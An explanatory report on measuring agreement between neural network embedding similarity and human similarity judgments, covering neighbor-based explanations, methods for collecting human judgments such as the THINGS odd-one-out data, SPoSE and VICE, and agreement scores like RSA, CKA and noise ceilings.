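# Measuring agreement between learned embedding similarity and human similarity judgments

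## What does it mean for a network and a person to agree about similarity?

A neural network that works with images or text turns each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The network's later steps use only those numbers, so the closeness of two embeddings is used to measure how similar the inputs are. People can judge the similarity of the same inputs, and psychologists have collected such judgments since the 1950s. Research on representational alignment compares these judgments with the similarity of the embeddings. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the degree to which two information-processing systems, natural or artificial, represent things alike.

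Cognitive scientists compare network and human similarity judgments to find out whether a network is a fair model of human perception. Engineers have a more practical interest because a program can justify a prediction by pointing to similar past cases. For example, it might label an X-ray as probable pneumonia because it resembles earlier X-rays that showed pneumonia. In such a neighbor explanation, the embeddings determine which cases are shown, and a person judges whether they resemble the new one. The explanation looks absurd if the person sees no resemblance, but seeing one is not enough reason to believe the explanation, even though it makes it convincing.

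### From an input to a distance

The encoder is the part of a network that produces the embedding. It receives an image as pixel values, and each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights learned in training, and passes the results on. Researchers usually take the embedding from the last layer before the output, where it may hold several hundred numbers or more. Nobody decides in advance what any of these numbers will stand for.

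Two formulas turn a pair of embeddings into a single figure. For Euclidean distance, subtract the lists number by number, square the differences, add them and take the square root. For cosine similarity, multiply the lists number by number and add the products (the dot product), then divide by the lengths of both lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they stand at right angles.

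Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers for a photograph, one that tracks the background and one that tracks the animal's shape. The query is a duck on a lake, with the embedding (3, 1). Item A is a goose on a lake, at (4, 1). Item B is a duck on a lawn, at (1, 2).

| Item | Cosine with the query | Euclidean distance from the query |
|---|---|---|
| A (4, 1) | 13 / (√10 · √17) = 0.997 | 1 |
| B (1, 2) | 5 / (√10 · √5) = 0.707 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |

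Both measures rank A first, but a person who attends to the animal may well choose B, the other duck. The shape number does not explain that choice, because the query and A both have the value 1 while B has 2, so a distance that ignored the background would still favor A. The person is using something about ducks that this embedding, which describes the animal with a single number, does not contain.

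Sometimes an embedding contains the information people use to judge similarity but weights it differently than they do. Suppose the first number in each embedding encodes the background and the second encodes the animal's shape. The query, an animal on a lake, is at (3, 1). A different animal on the same lake is at (3, 2), and an animal with the query's shape on a lawn is at (1, 1). The lake picture is closer to the query by Euclidean distance (1 against 2) and more similar by cosine (0.965 against 0.894). If we compare only the shape numbers, the lawn picture is closer. A correction fitted to human judgments can fix the weighting, but it cannot recover information the encoder left out.

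The choice of formula matters too. An item at (6, 2) has a cosine of exactly 1 with the query, even though it is farther from the query than B is. (Cosine and distance rank items identically when every embedding has length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine.) *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that training can determine the dot products a model relies on but leave the cosines between its embeddings arbitrary. In the duck example, suppose a model multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Dividing every background number by ten and multiplying the background weight by ten changes no prediction, but it raises the cosine between the query and B from 0.707 to 0.971.

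Real embeddings do not have one number for background and another for shape, but the toy example is more realistic than it seems. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes, then measured the cosine between each scene's embedding and the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. At one network size, the average cosine was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, which both learned by matching images with text, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learned from images alone. For the image-text encoders at least, a scene's embedding is close to the sum of an object part and a background part, so the background contributes even when only the object matters.

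### Deciding by neighbors, or illustrating with them

A nearest-neighbor classifier predicts labels directly from these distances. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) built one from a trained encoder without changing its weights. They ran the 1.28 million labeled training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, through the encoder and stored each embedding with its label. To classify a new photograph, the program computes its embedding, retrieves the nearest stored embeddings by cosine distance, and takes a vote among their labels.

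Votes can count equally or shrink with distance or rank. Geirhos and colleagues propose weighting each neighbor's vote by 1/(2 + rank). Suppose the two nearest neighbors are labeled "duck" and the next three "goose". Equal voting gives goose, three to two. If the nearest neighbor has rank 0, rank voting gives duck, with 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 against 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.62 for goose. With a large DINOv2 encoder, the single nearest neighbor had the right label for 81.1% of test photographs. Equal voting raised that to 83.2%, and rank voting to 83.6%. A linear classifier on the same kind of embedding reached 86.3%, 2.7 points above rank voting.

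In a nearest-neighbor classifier, the stored neighbors and their weights determine the label. Deleting a stored photograph removes its vote, and a user who is shown the neighbors and their weights can see which cases produced the label, but not why those cases lay near the query. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) observes that the distance rule is easy to follow, but that it is much harder to identify which input features drove a given prediction.

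Most neural classifiers compute a label with a final layer of weights, without consulting stored examples. A developer who wants a neighbor explanation searches the training set afterwards for items close to the query. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe such pairings of a classifier with a neighbor search as "twin systems". The neighbors serve to explain the label, although the classifier did not use them to compute it. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, defends the practice on the usual grounds that most learning methods tend to put similar items in the same class, though exceptions necessarily exist.

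*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the training example with the highest last-layer cosine similarity to a test item belonged to the class the model had predicted. On average, it did about 89% of the time. In the other cases, using that example to explain the prediction would produce statements like "this is a cat, because a similar image was a dog".

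A common way of choosing the neighbor hides such mismatches. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) define justifying a prediction as searching only the training examples that have the predicted label. If a classifier labels the query "duck", the search skips the goose, with a similarity of 0.997, and returns the duck, with a similarity of 0.707. The neighbor shown therefore always supports the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong.

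### Three relations that come apart

Two items can have close embeddings, look alike to people, or share whatever determines their correct label. Each of these can be true without the others, but they are easy to treat as one because everyday cases tend to satisfy all three.

*NearID* (Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether embeddings place two images of the same object closer together than images of two similar objects against the same background. It uses image generators to replace the object in a picture with a similar but different one, keeping the background. An encoder passes a comparison if it scores the original picture as more similar to the same object on another background than to the replacement on the same background. SigLIP 2 passed 49% of comparisons, DINOv2 35% and CLIP 21%. The share of objects for which they passed every comparison was lower, at 30.7%, 20.4% and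 10.3% respectively. The replacements are hard by design, so these figures do not describe ordinary photo collections, but they do show that a shared background can outweigh the identity of the object, as the lake did in the toy example.

Cvejic and colleagues then trained a small module on top of SigLIP 2 to reject the impostors. One training objective raised the share of fully successful objects to 99.97%, but the correlation between the encoder's scores and people's ratings of how well generated pictures preserved their subject fell from 0.516 to 0.141. An embedding can therefore get better at telling objects apart while getting worse at matching human judgments. This trade-off is not inevitable, since the team's preferred objective reached 99.2% with a correlation of 0.545.

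People's similarity judgments can also miss the features that determine the label. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of two invented insect species that differ in head and body size but not in tail length or texture. They simulated a person's judgments as a weighted distance over the four features. When all four features had equal weight, the most similar-looking insect always had the correct label. When only tail length and texture counted, its label was correct half the time, which is chance level. Real annotators also sometimes choose a picture from the wrong class as the closer match. Conversely, Liu and colleagues show an accurate classifier whose nearest neighbor for a test image looks quite unlike that image to a person.

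A network and a person may pick the same neighbor for different reasons. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two items are both red and round, and a viewer may judge them similar because of their color while the model relies on their shape. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that shape and texture are correlated in natural photographs, so a comparison using such photographs can overstate how much people and networks rely on the same features. They add that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs.

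### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's prediction depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation, and argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. No one can observe a network's reasoning directly, so researchers use partial tests. Hanawa and colleagues compare a trained model's neighbors with those from a copy with random weights. If the two rankings hardly differ, the explanation does not depend on the model. Cosine similarity passed this test when computed on the last layer but failed when computed on raw inputs. Passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness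 as an open problem.

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person who sees it, and persuasive if it makes them more likely to accept the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats these as a single property, but it helps to separate them because an explanation can make sense to someone without changing what they do. For example, a viewer can find a neighbor sensible and still reject the prediction.

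A neighbor explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. For example, a classifier labels the duck on the lake "waterbird" because of the water. A second network, trained only to imitate human similarity judgments, searches the training set and returns the duck on the lawn. The viewer sees two ducks and concludes that the classifier recognized the bird, but the classifier's label would change if the query's duck were moved to the lawn. Such dependence on water is realistic. Zaazou and Thomas tested CLIP, with no further training, on pictures of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. It labeled 74.5% correctly on average, but only 51.3% for the worst pairing of bird and background.

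Users need help telling good predictions from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on this ability, known as appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice, rejecting incorrect advice, and being able to tell which is which. General trust in a system is a poor substitute, since a person who trusts an accurate system completely can still accept all of its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice stayed about the same (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

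Appropriate reliance is not enough to make an explanation trustworthy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights would always misrepresent the model's reasoning. A trustworthy explanation must therefore lead people to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones by showing them reasons the model used.

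Developers can now bring embeddings closer to human judgment. This may be useful, since Liu and colleagues found that people classified butterflies and chest X-rays more accurately with neighbors from such human-aligned embeddings. The main question is whether closer agreement makes neighbor explanations more trustworthy or only more persuasive. A similarity score cannot settle this, because it compares embeddings only with human judgments and does not depend on the correct labels or on the rule that turns an embedding into a prediction. For example, a user could see the same two ducks, from the same embedding with the same score, whether that embedding supplies the votes of a nearest-neighbor classifier or only the examples shown beside the output of a classifier that responds to water.

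## How are people's similarity judgments collected?

The meaning of a similarity score depends on the task people were given. Researchers mostly use four tasks: people rate how similar two items are, arrange items on a screen, choose which of two items is closer to a reference, or pick the odd one out of three. The tasks differ in how much information each answer provides and how many answers researchers need.

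### Rating pairs

In the rating task, a person sees two items and gives a number for how similar they are. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) used this task for six sets of 120 photographs each: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated pairs from the same set on a scale from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Each set contains 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs. More than 1,200 people gave 428,400 ratings in total, ten for each pair. Averaging the ratings for each pair gives a 120 × 120 table for each set, which researchers can compare with the table of embedding similarities for the same photographs.

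A rating gives the degree of similarity directly. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, point out that when each pair is rated separately, the ratings also don't constrain each other. A person can rate A as close to B and B as close to C but A as very far from C, even if no three points could have those distances. Any respondent that can give a number can also do the task. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* uses it with both people and language models, for words and for images.

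The main drawback of rating every pair is the number of pairs, (n² − n)/2 for n items, which roughly quadruples when the set doubles. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database*, a study of rock images, estimates that a person needs 5 to 10 minutes to rate the 66 pairs in a set of 12. Long sessions tire people, and they may start to use the rating scale differently, partly because they cannot see their earlier ratings.

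People use the same rating scale differently. Suppose Ana rates the similarity of a duck and a goose 8 and of a duck and a swan 6, while Ben rates them 5 and 3. Both think the goose is more like the duck than the swan is. But if only Ben rates the goose pair and only Ana rates the swan pair, the goose pair gets a 5 and the swan pair a 6, reversing the order they agree on. Averaging ten ratings per pair makes such reversals less likely but does not rule them out, because different people rate different pairs.

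### Arranging items on a screen

Kriegeskorte and Mur developed a faster task called multi-arrangement. A person drags pictures into an area on a computer screen, placing similar pictures close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Each placement sets a picture's distance to all the others, so the person makes many judgments with one mouse movement.

A flat screen cannot show every pattern of similarity. For example, three pictures can all be equally far apart, but four cannot. After the first arrangement, the program therefore asks the person to arrange smaller subsets. It mostly selects pictures that the person placed close together, because a small slip distorts a short distance more than a long one. The person spreads each subset over the whole area, so the same distance on the screen can represent different degrees of similarity in different arrangements. The program therefore uses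 only the ratios of distances within each arrangement, rescales the arrangements to match, and takes a weighted average for each pair. The resulting table can represent patterns that a single flat arrangement cannot, although the rules for choosing and combining subsets may affect the result.

Cichy, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2019), in *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics underlying perceived similarity for real-world objects*, had 20 people arrange 118 photographs of everyday objects, each from a different category. Within an hour, each person's arrangements gave similarity values for all 6,903 pairs. Rating that many pairs would take one person roughly 9 to 17 hours at the pace estimated for the rock images.

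King and colleagues (2019) also had 20 people arrange photographs, in two sets of 144. Each set contained three photographs from each of 48 object categories (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022, *Human alignment of neural network representations*). These data therefore show how similar people find photographs from the same category, which the Cichy data cannot.

Instructions can narrow what people count as similar. In Cichy's study, 20 people arranged photographs by their own sense of similarity, while other groups arranged the same photographs by shape, function, color or background. *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database* told people to ignore what the pictured items were and what they were for.

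Arrangements give only relative distances, so researchers cannot compare distances from separate sets. *SOLID*, a database of 201 sets of object images, solved this by having people arrange the images in each set and then rate selected pairs from all the sets, which put the distances on a common scale. *SOLID* also notes the criticism that arrangement limits the number of dimensions people can express.

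### Choosing between items

In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), a person sees a reference and two other items and says which of the two is more similar to the reference. Suppose the reference is the duck on the lake from the earlier example, and a person chooses the duck on the lawn over the goose on the lake. We learn that the person finds the reference more similar to the other duck, but not by how much, or how similar they find the goose to the duck on the lawn. BAPPS and NIGHTS, the datasets used to train the perceptual metrics LPIPS and DreamSim, consist of such choices.

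Choices avoid the problem of differing scales because they depend only on order. Two people who order a set of similarities in the same way make the same choices, even if they would give those similarities different numbers. Ana and Ben, for example, would both choose the goose over the swan. People do not need to be able to put a number on the similarity at all. Real disagreement remains, though, since people who order the pairs differently will choose differently.

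In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items, called a triplet, with no reference item, and picks the one least like the others. If the items are A, B and C and the person picks C, then A and B are more similar to each other than either is to C. One answer therefore gives two comparisons, while a 2AFC answer gives one.

Dropping the reference may also change how people judge. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, suggest that a reference can lead people to pick its most prominent feature and compare the other items on that feature alone. In the odd-one-out task, people must compare three pairs, and a single feature is less likely to decide all three comparisons. *VICE* does not test this conjecture.

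In both tasks, the third item affects which features matter. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used 2AFC with 600 photographs of materials and found that people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of how similar a pair is, so researchers need to show the pair with many different third items.

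Forced choices also hide uncertainty. Most people would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but there is no obvious odd one out among a knife, a table and a candelabra. A single response looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to show the same triplet to many people to tell the cases apart.

### THINGS

The largest of these datasets belongs to THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts with 26,107 photographs. Its creators selected the concepts to represent objects that have names in American English. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report 4.70 million odd-one-out responses from 12,340 people on Mechanical Turk in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. Each triplet showed photographs of three different concepts side by side. People were told to focus on the objects, but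 not what should make one of them the odd one out.

The number of possible triplets is

1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6 = 1,060,412,604,

or about 1.06 billion. Hebart and colleagues set aside 125,101 responses to measure consistency, which leaves 4,574,059. Even if each of these concerned a different triplet, they would cover only 0.43% of the possibilities, or about one in 230. The coverage of pairs is much better. There are about 1.72 million pairs of concepts, and the researchers chose triplets so that each pair would appear about equally often. On average a pair appeared eight times, and 98% of pairs appeared at least six times.

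The responses set aside came from repeated triplets. In one part of the study, people saw triplets from a fixed set of 1,000 twice within the same task, at least 16 trials apart. In another, different people answered the same 1,000 triplets. Researchers can use these repeats to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people disagree. Two further sets of 1,000 were used to check that data quality stayed stable over time.

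The behavioral study used only one photograph of each concept, although the database has at least 12. The responses can show that people find a duck more like a goose than like a car, but not which of two duck photographs is more like a third. Neighbor explanations often depend on comparisons between images of the same class, because the neighbors shown usually belong to the predicted class. The newer Levels dataset, from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, covers both broad and fine distinctions.

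### Turning choices into dimensions

Eight appearances are too few to estimate the similarity of a pair on its own, especially when the third object is different each time. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, introduced a model called SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) that pools the evidence across objects. SPoSE gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and uses the dot product of two lists as the similarity of the objects. For a triplet of objects i, j and k, the probability that a person pairs i with j and leaves out k is

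P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

Suppose each list has just two numbers, one for food and one for redness. Let a tomato be (2, 1), milk (1.5, 0) and a lipstick (0, 1.5).

| Pair | Dot product | Exponential | Probability of being paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and milk | 3 | 20.09 | 0.786 |
| Tomato and lipstick | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.175 |
| Milk and lipstick | 0 | 1 | 0.039 |

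The model predicts that 79% of people will leave out the lipstick. If we replace the milk with a rock at (0, 0), the probability that people pair the tomato with the lipstick rises from 0.175 to 0.69. The third object changes the choice even though the numbers for the tomato and the lipstick stay the same.

In practice, nobody specifies food or redness in advance. SPoSE starts with random numbers, 90 per object in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, and adjusts them to make the following sum as small as possible:

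−Σ log P(pair chosen) + λ Σ |x|

The first term is large when the model gives a low probability to the pairs people chose. The second adds up the numbers in all the lists, so it pushes any number that does little to explain the choices toward zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Zheng and colleagues picked the value with which the model best predicted choices held out from training. Many dimensions shrank almost to zero, so they discarded those and kept 49. A typical object used 14 of them.

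Researchers interpret a dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it. Some dimensions correspond to categories such as animals or food, others to materials such as metal or wood, and others to visual properties such as being colorful. Not allowing negative values makes this easier, because researchers can read each value as the amount of a property an object has, and a shared property can only make two objects more similar.

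The 49 dimensions, fitted to an early release of 1.45 million responses, predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets, compared with 33.3% for chance and a noise ceiling of 67.3%. With the full dataset, Hebart and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions. Overall accuracy did not improve, but some dimensions became more specific. For example, one represented desserts rather than food in general. The new model also predicted similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles better for seven of eight existing sets of ratings.

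It is less clear that people use these dimensions when they choose. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* had 21 new participants rate videos on each of 28 dimensions that SPoSE had found in judgments of action videos. Participants saw example videos for each dimension instead of its name. Similarities computed from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with those computed from the model's values. People can therefore recognize and apply the dimensions, which makes it more plausible that they use them when choosing, but the experiment did not test this directly.

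VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), a later method, uses the same formula for choices but estimates a mean and a standard deviation for every number, and the standard deviation indicates how uncertain the number is. VICE starts by assuming that many numbers are close to zero while the rest vary widely, whereas SPoSE's penalty also shrinks the large numbers that matter most. VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values on it that are above zero with at least 95% probability.

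On the early THINGS data, VICE was about as accurate as SPoSE (63.8% against 63.7%), but its dimensions were more stable. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran each method 20 times from different random starting points. About 87% of VICE's dimensions recurred across runs, compared with 81% of SPoSE's. VICE kept 44 dimensions on average, and SPoSE kept 52. When trained on only 5% of the training responses, SPoSE did slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better.

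SPoSE and VICE cannot represent a new image because, unlike an encoder, they do not take pixels as input. They fit a separate list of numbers for each object to the choices people made about it. A photograph that appeared in no triplet therefore has no list until people judge it, even if it shows a kind of object that people have already judged. A program that explains predictions about new images still needs an encoder, although the human dimensions can serve as a target for training one. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses SPoSE's dimensions this way for language models that also process images.

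### Who the raters are

According to the VICE paper, the Mechanical Turk workers who supplied the early THINGS responses were all in the United States. In the full dataset, 6,619 workers reported being female and 4,400 male, and the average age was 37 among those who gave their age. Workers earned 10 cents for every 20 triplets. The median response took 2.8 seconds, so with the half-second pause between triplets, a typical worker would earn a little over $5 an hour.

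Paying workers by the task rewards speed. Hebart and colleagues discarded 14.8% of the 5.5 million responses they collected because workers had answered too fast, clicked too repetitively, or reported more than three different ages. A worker who looks for two seconds and chooses by the most obvious feature can still pass these filters, so the resulting data may overstate the importance of such features.

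Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the remaining disagreement, because people are much more consistent with themselves than with one another. Hebart and colleagues used the repeated triplets to estimate a ceiling of about 68% for predicting the choices of people in general, and 86% for predicting a person's choice from their own earlier answer. The second figure may be too high, since some people may have remembered what they chose a minute before.

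Because it was crowdsourced, the dataset also doesn't describe any individual in full. The average worker answered about 380 triplets out of a billion. Workers could answer as many as they liked, so those who answered more have more influence on the result. SPoSE and VICE combine all the responses into a single set of numbers, as if everyone shared the same sense of similarity. The arrangement task gives a complete table for each person, but the Cichy and King datasets have only 20 people each.

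Similarity judgments may also depend on expertise. Muttenthaler and colleagues note in the VICE paper that a chef may group foods differently from other people. A radiologist may also see similarities between X-rays that a Mechanical Turk worker would miss, so even if an embedding agrees closely with crowd workers' judgments, its nearest neighbors could look wrong to the specialist using them.

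## How is agreement scored, and what can a high score miss?

Researchers use several scores to measure how well an embedding matches human similarity judgments, and these scores can give different impressions of the same network. The invented data below illustrate this with six pairs of items. Each pair has a human similarity rating from 0 to 10 and the cosine between a network's embeddings of the two items.

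| Pair | People's rating | Network's cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Goose and swan | 9 | 0.7 |
| Duck and goose | 8 | 0.8 |
| Duck and swan | 7 | 0.9 |
| Duck and truck | 3 | 0.3 |
| Goose and truck | 2 | 0.2 |
| Swan and truck | 1 | 0.1 |

In both columns, any two birds are more similar than a bird and a truck. But the three pairs of birds come in opposite orders.

### Scoring individual choices

Odd-one-out accuracy works on triplets. For each triplet, a program computes the cosines of the three pairs, finds the most similar pair, and takes the remaining item as the network's odd one out. The score is

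accuracy = (triplets where the network's odd one out is the person's) / (all triplets)

The four items form four triplets. Three of them include the truck, which is the odd one out for both people and the network. In the fourth, people pair the goose with the swan and leave out the duck, but the duck and the swan have the highest cosine, so the network's odd one out is the goose. The network matches people on three of the four triplets, an accuracy of 75%. Guessing would give 33.3%, because each triplet has three possible answers. In a 2AFC task, guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 75% would be closer to chance.

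In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues call this score zero-shot accuracy because it uses the embedding without fitting anything to human answers. The score depends only on which pair is most similar, so a margin of 0.01 over the next pair counts as much as a margin of 0.5.

The softmax choice model uses the size of the lead. It replaces the exponential of the dot product in the SPoSE formula with exp(S/T), where S is any similarity measure. The constant T, called the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the choice.

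For the three birds, the cosines give these probabilities:

| Pair kept together | Cosine | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck and swan | 0.9 | 0.367 | 0.665 |
| Duck and goose | 0.8 | 0.332 | 0.245 |
| Goose and swan | 0.7 | 0.301 | 0.090 |

Lowering the temperature T makes the predictions more confident but doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays the same. The penalty for each answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice, does change. For someone who pairs the goose with the swan, it rises from 1.20 at T = 1 to 2.41 at T = 0.1 because the mistaken prediction is more confident. Averaged over many answers, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the proportions of people's answers. It also changes smoothly as the embedding changes, whereas accuracy jumps only when two pairs swap places,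 so researchers use the penalty for fitting and report the accuracy.

### Comparing whole tables

Ratings and arrangements give a similarity for every pair, so researchers can compare the complete human table with the network's. This is representational similarity analysis (RSA). Muttenthaler and colleagues used it for the Cichy and King arrangements, with Spearman's rank correlation as the measure of agreement. Spearman's formula replaces each similarity with its rank among the m pairs. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and there are no ties, then

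ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

Among the six pairs above, the goose and the swan rank first for people and third for the network, while the duck and the swan rank third for people and first for the network. The other four pairs have the same rank in both columns, so Σd² = 4 + 4 = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Because ρ depends only on ranks, it can be high even if people's ratings don't rise in proportion to the cosines.

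A correlation like this can come mostly from differences between categories, as it does here. The same problem arises when researchers compare people with one another. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* reports that all but two of 120 correlations between pairs of participants were significantly above zero. Shared categories alone could have produced that result, so the researchers repeated the analysis within categories and found that people still agreed in most of the categories they tested. Researchers should also check a network's RSA score within categories.

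Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables, but it uses the values instead of the ranks. For embeddings A and B of the same items, K_A and K_B hold the dot products of all pairs, and a bar marks a table shifted so that every row and column averages zero. In the notation of *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), linear CKA is

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the cell-by-cell products of the two tables, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. Researchers mostly use it to compare networks. To compare a network with people, they need a full table of human similarities or a list of numbers for each object, such as SPoSE and VICE provide.

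CKA can overstate agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected score of two unrelated embeddings is above zero and grows with the ratio of embedding length to number of items. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates this with random numbers for 1,024 imaginary items. As the number of features grew to 250,000, ordinary CKA falsely indicated similarity, while a corrected version did not. The problem is worst for small image sets. An embedding of 2,048 numbers, for example, has 17 times as many numbers as Cichy's study has photographs. Corrections help, but according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), no estimator of CKA is entirely free of bias.

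The score can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between two otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) identifies duplicated features as another source of error for both CKA and RSA. In the duck example from the start of the report, suppose an encoder outputs the background number twice, so that the query (3, 1) becomes (3, 3, 1) and the duck on the lawn (1, 2) becomes (1, 1, 2). The embeddings contain no new information, but their cosine rises from 0.707 to 0.749.

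Searching for the best layer adds another error, whichever score is used. A network with 24 layers has 24 chances to match the human table, and the highest of 24 noisy scores tends to be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly shuffling which item in one table corresponds to which in the other and rerunning the whole procedure, including the layer search. This shows what scores arise by chance, and they count only the part of the real score above a threshold that few shuffled scores exceed. Muttenthaler and colleagues report the better of two layers for some networks, but with millions of THINGS answers, a clear difference between two layers is unlikely to be luck.

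Even an accurate score gives only the degree of agreement, not the reasons for it. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, looked for those reasons by treating the image classifier VGG-16 as a participant. They computed its odd one out for 20 million triplets and extracted dimensions from these choices, as VICE does from human choices. Most human dimensions concerned what things are, such as food or technology. More of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed the two. Odd-one-out accuracy doesn't reflect this difference when the network and humans choose the same item.

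### Fitting the embedding before scoring it

A linear probe is a correction, fitted to human judgments, for an embedding that weights information differently than people do. It multiplies each embedding x by a table of weights W, and the similarity of two items becomes

Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ)

A diagonal W can only rescale each number separately. In the earlier example, where a shared lake outweighed the animal's shape, multiplying every background number by 0.1 shrinks the distance from the query to the matching animal on the lawn from 2 to 0.2. The distance to the other animal on the lake stays at 1. A full W can also make each new number a weighted sum of all the old ones.

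Researchers choose the W that minimizes

−(1/n) Σ log P(pair chosen) + λ‖W‖²

over n human answers. The first term is the softmax penalty from above, and the second keeps the weights small. With an embedding of 2,048 numbers, a full W has about 4.2 million weights, nearly as many as THINGS has answers. To check that the probe has learned something general, Muttenthaler and colleagues divide the objects into two sets, fit W on triplets from one and measure accuracy on triplets from the other.

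When λ is very large, the second term in the formula above pushes all the weights to zero, which makes all similarities equal and every choice a guess. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, instead penalize the difference between W and a table that multiplies every number by the same constant. With this penalty, a very large λ leaves the original embedding unchanged except for its overall scale.

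Probes can raise scores a great deal. In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (2020), an early use of the method, a linear transformation raised the share of correctly predicted two-way choices from 67.8% to 90.3%. The best version treated one item of each pair as an anchor and compared the other with it, so the similarity of A to B could differ from that of B to A.

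The higher score after probing applies to the transformed embedding, so it can overstate how sensible neighbor explanations will look if a program searches for neighbors in the original embedding. If the program searches the transformed embedding while the classifier still uses the original one, the neighbors may look plausible but not reflect how the classifier makes its decisions.

### What is the best possible score?

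No network can predict every answer in THINGS, because people disagree. Suppose that 60% of people leave out the first item of a triplet, 30% the second and 10% the third. A predictor that gives one answer per triplet does best by always naming the first item, and it then matches 60% of the answers. Two people picked at random agree less often, because they can also agree on an unpopular answer but usually don't:

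0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

The noise ceiling is the first figure, averaged over many triplets. In this example, a network that matches people's answers 55% of the time is still below the ceiling, even though people match one another's answers less often than that.

Hebart and colleagues estimated the ceiling from their repeated triplets by finding the share of people who gave the most common answer to each and averaging these shares. They note that this slightly overestimates the ceiling, because the most common answer gets some of its votes by chance. If 30 people guessed at random, the most popular of the three answers would still get about 42% of the votes on average, although nobody could predict the next guess more than a third of the time. Avitan and Golan avoid this overestimate by leaving out one person at a time and predicting that person's answer from the majority of the others.

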